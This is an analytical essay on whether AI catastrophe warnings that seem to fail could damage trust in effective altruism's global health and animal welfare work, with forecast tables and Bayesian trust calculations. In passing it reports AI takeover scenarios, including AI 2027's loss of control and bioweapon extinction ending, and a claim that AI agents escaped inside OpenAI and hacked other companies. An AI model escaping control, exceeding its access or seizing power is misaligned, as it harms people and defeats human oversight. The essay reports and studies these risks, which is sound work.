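# If AI catastrophe warnings appear to fail: the reputational risk to effective altruism's other causes

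## What is the worry, and why does it concern causes other than AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and then act on the answer with their money or careers. Its roots are in charitable giving. GiveWell, which assesses and recommends charities, dates from 2007. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes the founders' idea as treating charity like a mathematics problem, asking how many lives could be saved, or how much good could be done, for each dollar. The movement got its name in 2011. According to the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, outsiders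 in those early years knew it best for promoting charities in global health and development.

Effective altruists call the broad problems they work on causes. Global health is still a large one. The charities that GiveWell ranks highest protect children from malaria with nets and preventive drugs, supply vitamin A, and pay parents to have infants vaccinated. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) describes this work, along with less famous projects such as removing lead from paint and turmeric. Farm animals are another cause. The campaign group Anima International contributed over 33,000 of the 236,520 responses to a European Commission public consultation on animal welfare (*EA organization updates January 2026*, 2026). Other effective altruists work on catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, and on AI.

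Concern about AI started outside effective altruism. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. Effective altruists became a major force in the field around 2015. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began an AI programme in 2016. It quickly became the field's main grantmaker and had given $330 million to the field by 2023.

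The name "effective altruism" now covers both AI and global poverty, though accounts differ on how that happened. The journalist Dylan Matthews noticed a turn towards AI early. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls arriving at the movement's 2015 conference thinking of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people", and finding that most conversations were about AI. Matthews wrote an alarmed article for Vox, and several effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement had always used evidence to challenge received wisdom. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving and thinks the alarm was a mistake. Hostile critics claim, as in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, that AI was the core concern from the beginning and global poverty was what recruits were shown.

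The wider public heard little of this before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The next year, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These were AI risk warnings, meaning public statements that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, with or without a date or a probability. Many of the people who gave them had no tie to effective altruism, but the public still associated the warnings with the movement. In September 2026, after prominent figures in AI called for slower development, the US Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, 2026). Olvera complains that a movement that funded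 bednets is "now known for saying AI will kill us all", a view Olvera attributes to a loud minority.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, concedes in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis of any cause, but says that global health has for years received much more money. Coefficient Giving announced $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 alone, more than half of what it had given to AI work in all the years up to 2023, though this comparison excludes its AI grants since then. Global health therefore has more money at stake in a reputation that AI shapes.

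### A career adviser takes a bet

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, shows how far effective altruism has turned toward AI. It has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also researched and promoted careers in many other fields. In March 2025 it announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its new effort into helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

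In practice, 80,000 Hours would keep its articles on other problems online, though perhaps less prominently. It would still list roles unrelated to AI on its job board but set a higher bar for them. Staff would do little or no research into careers in other fields, and readers could assume that no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI would appear for the foreseeable future. 80,000 Hours accepted that those fields would become more neglected, and said it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

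Part of the bet was a timeline, a forecast of when AGI or another AI milestone will arrive. In the original announcement, 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 "plausible". Early in 2026, it changed the wording on its website to "within the next decade" and added a note that it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, though it gives each less than a 50% chance.

Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours has been speaking to a larger audience. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reported a staff of 50 and a career guide due from Penguin Random House in May 2026, with two new chapters on AI. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published in November 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours addressed people who will never work on AI. Wiblin (2026) argues that most Americans, Europeans and Australians already regard the pace of AI as dangerous, but that few of them yet treat the issue as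 a high priority. In September 2026, the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed global health and factory farming among the core problems. A visitor who comes to distrust the advice on AI will find those causes presented under the same name.

Readers have publicly pressed 80,000 Hours about the danger to other causes. One commenter on its 2025 announcement wanted the AGI work to have its own name, and another, untanglerfish, asked it to promise to return to its broader focus if short timelines turned out to be false.

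### From a failed warning to an unfunded net

Suppose a donor gives $4,000 a year to a charity that distributes malaria nets because GiveWell recommends it. The donor has not read the trials and relies on people who have. Over the years, people in the same movement also tell the donor that AI may soon end humanity. When no catastrophe comes, the donor decides that these people trust their own calculations too much, and stops giving to the charity.

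If a donor stops funding malaria nets because warnings about AI appear to have failed, the charity loses the money even though the nets work as well as before and the evidence for them never depended on a forecast about AI. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, credits donors who follow evaluators such as GiveWell with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 a life, so cancelling an annual gift of that size means, very roughly, one more death each year.

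For this to happen on a scale that matters, five claims have to hold:

1. The public identifies the movement with AI risk warnings.
2. People come to see those warnings as having failed.
3. The people who gave the warnings lose credibility.
4. The loss spreads to the movement's other causes.
5. The spread costs those causes donations, recruits or influence.

Each claim depends on the ones above it, so all five together are less likely to be true than any one of them. If each had a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones were true, the probability of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. (The 0.8 is only illustrative.) Each claim can also be true to different degrees and for some audiences but not others. A small loss of trust among a few large donors could do more damage than a large loss among people who would never have given.

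Some familiar complaints about AI's place in the movement don't depend on a warning failing. Matthews feared in 2015 that AI would draw people away from helping the poor and animals. When 80,000 Hours stops researching other careers, those careers lose out even if every forecast about AI comes true. One sceptic, commenting on Matthews's essay, suggested that AI safety had already alienated people and reduced the movement's momentum. Officials who oppose AI regulation also have reason to make political attacks whether the warnings are right or wrong. All of these harms come from giving AI so much attention, and they would make it harder to measure the harm done by a failed warning.

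Each link needs different evidence. For the first, the obvious source is surveys that ask people what they associate with effective altruism. Headlines and official posts show only that journalists and officials make the connection. A donor who found GiveWell by searching for good charities may never have heard of effective altruism, in which case the first link doesn't hold for that donor.

Whether people see the warnings as having failed depends on what the warners said, what then happened, and what the audience remembers. 80,000 Hours called AGI by 2030 plausible, which allows for its not arriving by then, but a listener may remember the year and forget the word "plausible". The useful records are repeated polls and the original wording of the warnings. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That figure can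 serve as a baseline, and a sharp fall after some well-known date had passed would be evidence for the second link.

*The social disincentives of warning about unlikely risks* (Caviola, 2024) summarises ten studies by Caviola and three colleagues, which found that people are reluctant to warn of unlikely disasters because they could look bad if nothing happened. The studies show what potential warners fear, but not whether they would actually lose credibility, and people can be wrong about how others will judge them. Better evidence would come from experiments in which people see a forecast fail and then rate the forecaster, or from records of how communities respond after false alarms.

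The fourth link is a claim about reputational spillover, which is a change in how far people trust one cause or organisation because of the conduct or errors of another. One could test it by comparing causes that share a name with similar causes that do not. If gifts to the bed-net charities that effective altruists recommend fell after an embarrassment over AI, while gifts to other health charities held steady, spillover would be a reasonable explanation. If both fell, a recession could also explain the drop. The closest precedent is the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was the movement's best-known donor, though that case involved fraud rather than a mistaken forecast.

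Harm to other causes should show up in donation records, new pledges, job applications and officials' willingness to meet. Attitudes are a poor substitute for these measures, because people often think less of an organisation but keep giving it money. A poll of the general public would also reveal little about funding when one funder can commit $175 million in a single announcement. Lost influence is harder to trace than lost money. Anima International's 33,000 responses in Brussels would carry less weight if Commission officials came to regard the people behind them as cranks, but financial records would not show this.

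### Who bears the damage

A failed warning could harm later warnings about AI, effective altruism's other causes, and trust in the movement's method of reasoning.

Most published discussion of "crying wolf" over AI concerns the cry-wolf effect, in which people trust or respond to later warnings less because earlier ones were false alarms. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* illustrates this with a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, so the doctor warns against going higher. A cautious doctor will be wrong repeatedly before the patient reaches a dangerous dose, and by then the patient may have stopped listening. The patient who ignores the warnings is also the one who suffers.

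*How much should the ideal person cry wolf?* defends frequent alarms by arguing that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth raising to prevent it. This calculation takes the harm of a false alarm as given. If each one also does as much harm to malaria work or animal welfare as it does to the shepherds, the total harm per alarm doubles, and the number worth raising drops to forty-nine. The added harm would fall on caged hens and children who need bed nets, who have no part in the argument about AI.

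Damage to the reputation of effective altruism's method would spread further than damage to its name, and would affect some causes more than others. Effective altruists ask people to accept an odd conclusion if the numbers support it, and to take a small chance of enormous harm seriously. Someone who saw that reasoning produce an apparent false alarm might keep funding malaria nets, because trials support them, but refuse to fund pandemic preparation, where the case relies more on estimates. They might also refuse to fund groups that reason this way but have never called themselves effective altruists.

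Matthews's change of mind is an example of the same process in reverse. After watching a small community turn out to be right about the importance of AI, Matthews now reports trusting that community much more. This is one case, from someone who works for a funder of AI safety, and it doesn't show how far trust earned on AI carries over to advice about malaria or hens. The worry about the movement's other causes depends on that question, but much less has been published on it than on crying wolf.

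## What would it mean for AI warnings to fail, and have any failed so far?

For warnings about AI to cost a malaria charity money, people must first decide that the warnings failed. Four things could lead them to think so. AI progress could stall. AI could become very powerful without doing great harm. The catastrophe could come much later than people expected. Or people could take the warnings seriously enough to prevent it.

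AI warnings would fail most clearly if AI progress stalled. If the best AI systems of 2032 were hardly better than those of 2026, anyone who had forecast AGI by 2032 would have been wrong about the technology, and the public could confirm this by using the products. A stall wouldn't refute the argument that AGI would be dangerous if built, but most of the people who had listened to that argument would have stopped.

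If AI became powerful and did no great harm, the people who warned of disaster would have been right about the technology and possibly wrong about the danger. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% also puts the chance of avoiding it at 90%, so a single good outcome would not show whether the fear was baseless or the world had come through a real risk.

Suppose AI becomes able to overpower humanity in 2045, and does so. A warning given in 2026 would have been right about the danger, but for nineteen years it would have looked like a false alarm, because the world would have looked just like one in which AI is harmless. People might well stop listening before the danger arrived.

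People who warn of AI catastrophe would face a similar problem if it were prevented, because when people act on a warning and avert the disaster, the warning looks afterwards like a false alarm. This is the prevention paradox, and the usual example is Y2K. For decades programmers had stored years as two digits, and in the late 1990s people feared that computers would misread the year 2000 and bring down banks, hospitals and power grids. Programmers had been repairing the code for more than a decade when the press took notice. Governments spent billions, a United Nations centre tracked each country's readiness, and Russia and the United States worked together so that a glitch in an early-warning system would not start a nuclear war. The date passed quietly, and many people concluded that the fuss had been for nothing.

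People who warn about AI like the comparison with Y2K, but if no AI catastrophe comes, it will be much harder to show which piece of work prevented it. Y2K engineers could point to the faulty code and knew how to fix it, and governments were fairly confident before midnight that the worst would not happen. There is no agreed fix for AI systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

People whose warnings were simply wrong can also claim that they prevented a disaster. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, an essay from late 2025, predicted that when progress disappointed, someone would say that AI had been on course all along and that safety measures had held it back. Several of the forecasts from autumn 2026 do assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies slowed it in 2027, those forecasts would go untested, and sceptics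 would probably count them as wrong anyway.

### What the warners said

Some of the best-known warnings have no date. The one-sentence statement of 2023 called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, but gave neither a year nor a probability. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving estimates a chance of about 50% that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI, but gives no year (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). The blogger Scott Alexander has put the probability of extinction at between one in five and one in three, also undated, as the psychologist Steven Pinker points out in a rebuttal (Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). Such warnings can't be proved wrong by a particular year passing without catastrophe, which protects the people who give them but also gives critics a fair complaint.

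In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton predicted, with low confidence, that AI would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, and he gave the same range in 2024 and 2025. Taken literally, this moves the latest date from 2043 to 2045, though even the "AI bubble" essay concedes that this reading may be too literal. Hinton was also forecasting when the technology would arrive, and it could arrive on time without killing anyone.

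The warnings became more specific in September 2026. Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic on September 8, and *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) attributes that month's alarm largely to his resignation. Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Taken literally, this is a claim about what his colleagues believe, and it could be true even if humanity survives the decade. By the time Marcus wrote a headline to rebut it, the claim had become that AI is going to kill all humans by 2030.

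Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon in a post that drew 37 million views. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning, according to Franzen, that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months.

In November Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave about a one in three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans in every way, within a year. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Shlegeris as thinking that if this happens, the AIs will probably take over. In a better-known line, Shlegeris put at "maybe 20%" the chance that within a year AI stops people from going about life normally, because they are dead or enslaved or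 because of collateral damage such as a major war. The two estimates agree if "probably" means about 60%, since a third of 60% is 20%. But the 20% covers wars and released bioweapons as well as takeover, so it is not a 20% chance of extinction.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went as fast as they could. He also gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within the year if nobody slows down. At the Hinton Lectures that month, he said that building AI as quickly as possible would carry something like a 50% chance of takeover.

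Press coverage has already blurred these statements. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) attaches "over the next year or so" to the coin flip, although the words it quotes from Christiano contain no date. It also attributes the "maybe 20 percent" sentence to Christiano. That sentence is almost certainly Shlegeris's, because *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) had quoted it under his name five days earlier. If November 2027 passes without a catastrophe, some readers will remember a failed 20% warning from an OpenAI board member who had said something closer to 10%.

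### The moving date of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the warning most firmly tied to a date. In one of its endings, humans irreversibly lose control of AI in late 2027, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its authors, said they were highly uncertain when they announced it. Pinker acknowledges that 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later, but few people who hear the title will know this. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think it 70% likely that the event will come later or never.

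The group has since revised its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Two months later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what had happened in 2025. They found that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

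Forecasts then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines still.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI so good at research that a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

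Their main reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters had been too cautious, since in August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had used a model that gave less than a 4% chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November.

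The table below arranges the main warnings and forecasts by when someone could check them.

| Can be checked | Who and when | What they said | Odds and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By September 2027 | Amodei, September 2026 | AI could take over the entire internet | "Potentially" |
| November 2027 | Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1%; higher at full speed |
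| November 2027 | Shlegeris, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | About one in three; if so, takeover is probable |
| November 2027 | Shlegeris, November 2026 | AI ends normal life within a year | Maybe 20% |
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Late 2027, then 2030 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Loss of control, then near-extinction, in one ending | 2027 the most likely single year; medians later |
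| 2028 to 2043 | Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than people | Low confidence |
| About 2030 | Coxon, September 2026 | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by then | None given |
| September 2036 | Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Above 10% |
| No date | Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% |
| No date | Extinction statement, 2023 | Extinction risk should be a global priority | None given |

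None of the deadlines in the table has passed.

### The search for a failed prediction

People were accusing the warners of crying wolf well before these dates. In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, suggested that AI safety advocates had a credibility problem because new systems kept coming out and the world had not ended. The next month, one advocate looked for the failed predictions behind such complaints, counting only specific predictions of an AI catastrophe that events had since disproved. None of the accusations the advocate had collected cited one. A public request on Twitter produced several candidates, but none qualified.

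OpenAI at first held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. It was concerned about misinformation and similar misuse and never forecast a catastrophe, though people still cite the decision as proof of panic.

Other candidates for failed warnings were proposals to regulate AI above computing thresholds that now look far too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, recommended strict controls on models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ computing operations, arguing that such a model could pose an existential risk if it were seriously misaligned. Meta had released a model above the lower figure before the report came out. Someone also alleged that the protest group Stop AI had once demanded that every model above that figure be deleted because any of them might cause extinction. The advocate could not confirm this, but thought it the clearest case of crying wolf.

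The advocate was right to distinguish proposed rules from forecasts, since a town that requires fire escapes has not predicted a fire. But the public may not make that distinction. If campaigners ask a government to withdraw a model as a possible threat to humanity, and millions of people then use that model to write emails, the campaigners will look wrong whatever their exact words were.

This search is weak evidence that no failed predictions existed. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the advocate's followers were mostly sympathetic. The strict test also did not count exaggeration, which may do more damage than false forecasts. One reader objected that people can mislead without stating a falsehood, and that audiences are entitled to hold it against them. The advocate conceded that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not emerge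 within ten years at most.

At least one prominent warner has missed a dated forecast about AI. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. According to the "AI bubble" essay, nothing close to that had happened by September, and Amodei then defended the prediction as true within Anthropic and at some other companies, before narrowing it to many teams. He was forecasting progress and made no claim of danger, but a listener who later hears him warn about the internet may well remember the forecast.

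### Why a stall now looks unlikely

The "AI bubble" essay was based on the expectation that progress would disappoint. It said that AGI was not even close and that businesses could do little of value with generative AI. There was respectable evidence for this view at the time. In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and over that year the AGI forecast on the prediction site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033. The essay compared people who kept moving their AGI dates to Elon Musk, who for about seven years had promised self-driving Teslas within roughly a year.

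Within a year, this premise was out of date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what METR's figures would imply if the acceleration continued smoothly. About a year's worth of progress had brought AI from speeding up research modestly to nearly doubling its pace. At the doubled pace, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks. These intervals add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, by which time the formula gives infinite progress. Cotra calls this reasoning naive and expects software to hit a ceiling at some point, though very far above today's systems. Even if the true pace is much slower, AI progress is far from stalling.

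Forecasts of fast AI progress have generally done better than the scepticism about them. Dylan Matthews, who feared in 2015 that AI was a wrong turn for effective altruism, now calls that judgement extremely obviously wrong. He points to predictions about AI in 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024. These were very accurate, and their main error was underestimating AI companies' revenue. A long-standing sceptic who replied to Matthews once thought a forecast of AGI by 2047 was ludicrously optimistic, but now thinks that the AI safety community, if anything, underestimated progress.

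The essay's point about reputation could hold even if its premise is wrong. Its author suggested that a crash in AI investment might harm effective altruism by discrediting the idea that AGI is near. That could happen even while the technology improves, because share prices depend on profits. Patel was already asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing while progress had doubled. After the dot-com crash, many people thought for a while that the internet had been oversold, even though it kept growing, and the public could similarly mistake a crash in AI shares for a stall in the technology.

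### The critics' best case

People who warned of an AI catastrophe could still be wrong about it, even though they were right about AI's progress. Matthews concedes only that it was a mistake to dismiss the possibility that AI would matter enormously, and the people who took that possibility seriously still disagree about how dangerous AI is. The best critics of 2026 question whether powerful AI would lead to disaster.

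The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably exist one day, but he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would kill every human, even if it wanted to. On this view, knowing about AI gives the people who build it no special knowledge of war or of how societies survive disasters. A faster model next year would not resolve this objection. The objection applies more to extinction than to takeover, which is what Christiano and Shlegeris mostly warn about, because an AI could seize control of governments and leave most people alive.

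Marcus adds that the warnings have backfired, because every claim that AI will kill us all brings AI companies more investment. If he is right, the warnings do harm even when they are true. Franzen would rather people worried about humans who use AI to oppress and kill other humans.

In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) questions whether the successful forecasts deserve credit. He groups *AI 2027* with *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, earlier books that used exponential growth to predict disaster. He argues that the AI forecasters gather what engineers and executives say they intend to build and present it as a prediction. He calls the results "design documents, not forecasts", and says trillions of dollars are going into making them come true. A forecaster who only repeated the companies' plans would have shown no special insight into what happens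 after those plans are carried out.

This is a good reason not to trust people's predictions of catastrophe just because they predicted AI progress correctly. But it explains less than it seems to. Musk also had a plan and plenty of money, and the self-driving cars did not arrive on schedule. Someone who could tell in advance which technology companies' plans would succeed knew something that most people didn't. And if the companies do intend to build what the scenario describes, that is a reason to worry.

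Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, objects to how the warnings are made, calling them "criti-hype", hyperbolic self-criticism that advertises a product's power. Jones argues that researchers offer round numbers such as 10% or 20%, journalists repeat them without asking for evidence, and the public no longer knows what to believe. Jones groups the warnings with other technology industry promises, including an end to spam by 2006 and people on Mars. Jones worries that people will overlook real threats, such as AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure, among the exaggerated ones.

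Jones wrote on 8 October that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, but four weeks later METR's report provided some. Jones also lumps the people who promised the end of spam together with those who now warn of extinction, though they are different people. Audiences often do the same, and Jones did it despite taking the dangers of AI seriously. Long before any of the warners' predicted dates arrived, Jones had concluded that they were crying wolf.

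### What if the danger is still ahead?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on existential risk, worried in 2023 that the AI warnings had succeeded too soon. He thought dangerous AI was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30, while the press was conveying great urgency. He described a scenario in which the public hears about extinction and then gets useful products, along with the everyday harms that other critics had predicted. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 has begun to look silly, and politicians who staked their reputations on it are embarrassed. The period of greatest danger then begins, and the people who gave the warnings need support from those who feel foolish for having supported them before.

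Other people concerned about AI risk disagreed. One replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years off, AI in 2033 would still be doing impressive things, with more obviously to come, so few people would see the warnings as a false alarm. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted this as a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another participant expected AI to affect so many jobs, schools and friendships that hardly anyone would dismiss it, even if research nearly stopped.

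The reply was that visible progress could instead make people think AI is harmless. People who use it every day and benefit from it will say that the doomsayers nearly held back something wonderful. Someone answered that the more widely people use AI, the more often it will be involved in something terrible, such as a suicide that a chatbot seemed to have encouraged. The defender of the first reply still thought that people don't turn against a technology they benefit from because it is strange.

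So far, events have supported the expectation that AI progress would keep the concern alive. AI has advanced quickly, and its failures have been hard to miss. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that from May 2026 AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet, and that by July they were hacking other companies. The *Politico* poll, in which most Americans saw a real risk, does not suggest that the public has stopped listening. But none of the summer's incidents came close to catastrophe, and people may conclude from a run of such incidents that AI accidents are survivable.

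Shorter forecasts have also changed this scenario. Ó hÉigeartaigh feared a long wait between the alarm and the danger, but there will be almost no wait if Lifland and colleagues are right. If they are wrong, their warning will have failed by the start of 2028 in a more specific way than the 2023 statement could, because that statement named no year.

As of December 2026, the warnings are more likely to appear to fail because AI becomes very powerful without causing a catastrophe than because AI progress stalls. The warners' own estimates support this. Christiano's implies a roughly 90% chance of reaching November 2027 without an AI takeover, and Shlegeris's implies about an 80% chance that normal life continues. Hubinger's, taken at its minimum, implies a chance of just under 90% that AI will not have killed everyone by 2036. If no catastrophe happens, someone who gave it a 10% chance would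 have no reason to be embarrassed, but people who remember only the warning might think otherwise.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it has no fallback in case the year passes without superintelligence.

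## How far should a warning that does not come true lower trust in the person who gave it?

If November 2027 passes without an AI takeover, a reasonable listener should trust Paul Christiano almost as much as before, because he put the risk nearer to 10% than to 1%. Someone who had called a takeover nearly certain should lose most of the listener's trust. A rough calculation of how much trust each should lose gives a standard for judging how people actually react.

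Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence. The listener starts with odds on two hypotheses and estimates how probable the evidence would be if each were true. The ratio of these probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. If the evidence was equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the odds should stay the same.

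### One warner, two hypotheses

Suppose someone warns of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, and a listener thinks the warner is equally likely to be calibrated or an alarmist. If the warner is calibrated, events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. An alarmist would give the same warning when the true risk was only 1%. The ten years then pass without a catastrophe.

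A quiet decade had a 90% chance if the warner was calibrated and a 99% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, so even odds become 0.91 to 1. The listener's trust, meaning the probability that the warner is calibrated, falls from 50% to about 48%. Other warnings would cost more:

| What the warner said | Chance of no catastrophe if calibrated | Chance if an alarmist | Trust afterwards |
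|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for the decade | 0.90 | 0.99 | 48% |
| 30% for the decade | 0.70 | 0.99 | 41% |
| 90% for the decade | 0.10 | 0.99 | 9% |
| 20% for the year, five years running | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 | 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95 | 26% |

How far trust should fall depends mostly on the probability the warner gave. The true risk under the alarmist hypothesis hardly matters. If it were 0.1% or 5% instead of 1%, trust after the first warning would still end up between 47% and 49%. Remembering the warner's probability correctly is therefore very important, because a listener who heard 10% and remembers 90% will lower their trust about seventeen times as much as they should.

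The first failed warning of a 20% chance of catastrophe lowers trust by only about five points. But a calibrated person who gives that warning for each of five years is committed to a 67% chance of catastrophe at some point in that period, so the combined loss of trust is fair.

That calculation assumes that each year's risk is independent of what happened in earlier years, which may be wrong. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe this year because they think AI is equally likely to be harmless or very dangerous, with a 40% chance of catastrophe each year if it is dangerous. After one quiet year, the probability that AI is dangerous falls from 50% to 37.5%, so their next warning should drop to 15%. To say 20% again, they need a new reason, such as more powerful AI.

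Astral Codex Ten distinguishes risks that grow over time from risks that don't. An elderly president becomes more likely to develop dementia each year, so early false alarms are a poor reason to ignore a later warning. False alarms count more against someone who warns before every election that the winner will abolish democracy, because that risk doesn't grow from one election to the next. The risk from AI is more like the first kind, as long as AI keeps becoming more capable.

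The starting odds also matter. Someone who was 90% sure that the warner was calibrated would drop only to 89% after the failed 10% warning, but to 48% after the failed 90% one. These calculations assume that nobody took precautions. If precautions had cut a real 10% risk to 2%, a decade without a catastrophe would be almost as likely under either hypothesis, and trust should barely change.

Losing trust in a warner is also no reason to think the risk is zero. In another of Astral Codex Ten's examples, a listener who thinks the chance of dictatorship after an election is tiny meets someone who puts it at 90%, and settles on 45%, about halfway between the two. After three elections without a dictator, the listener's estimate should be about 0.09%, most of the way back to the original. The listener has learned little about whether that original estimate was right.

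### How many false alarms are worth raising?

A warning can be worth giving even if it will probably turn out false. Roulston and Smith (2004) illustrate this with Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. In their example, an alarm costs $60 because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, and an unopposed wolf costs $600 because it takes three sheep worth $200 each. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Even if he judges the chances perfectly, as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false.

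The greater the potential loss, the more false alarms are worth tolerating. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as answering an alarm, the village does better to keep answering as long as there are fewer than ninety-nine false alarms for each true one. Most warnings of unlikely disasters can be expected to come to nothing, so it makes little sense to shame people for a single false alarm. It would be better to keep a record of their predictions and score it.

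This argument is correct, but it leaves out the harm to bystanders, such as charities that share the warner's name. The neighbours who answer the alarm may also value the flock less than the shepherd does. If a wolf is only ten times as bad for them as an alarm, they should stop coming once there are more than nine false alarms for every real one, even if the shepherd would accept more.

If false alarms make people stop responding, a forecaster may do better to warn only at higher probabilities. In Roulston and Smith's model, fewer people comply with warnings when the forecaster warns at lower probabilities. In one case, the loss is a hundred times the cost of acting, so the textbook rule is to warn at 1%. If listeners are only mildly intolerant of false alarms, about 40% would comply with warnings issued at that threshold, and about 79% would comply if the forecaster waited for 30%. If forecasts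 that high are fairly common, 30% is close to the best threshold, and using it cuts the expected cost by more than half. If listeners are very intolerant and confident forecasts are rare, raising the threshold cuts the expected cost by less than 5%.

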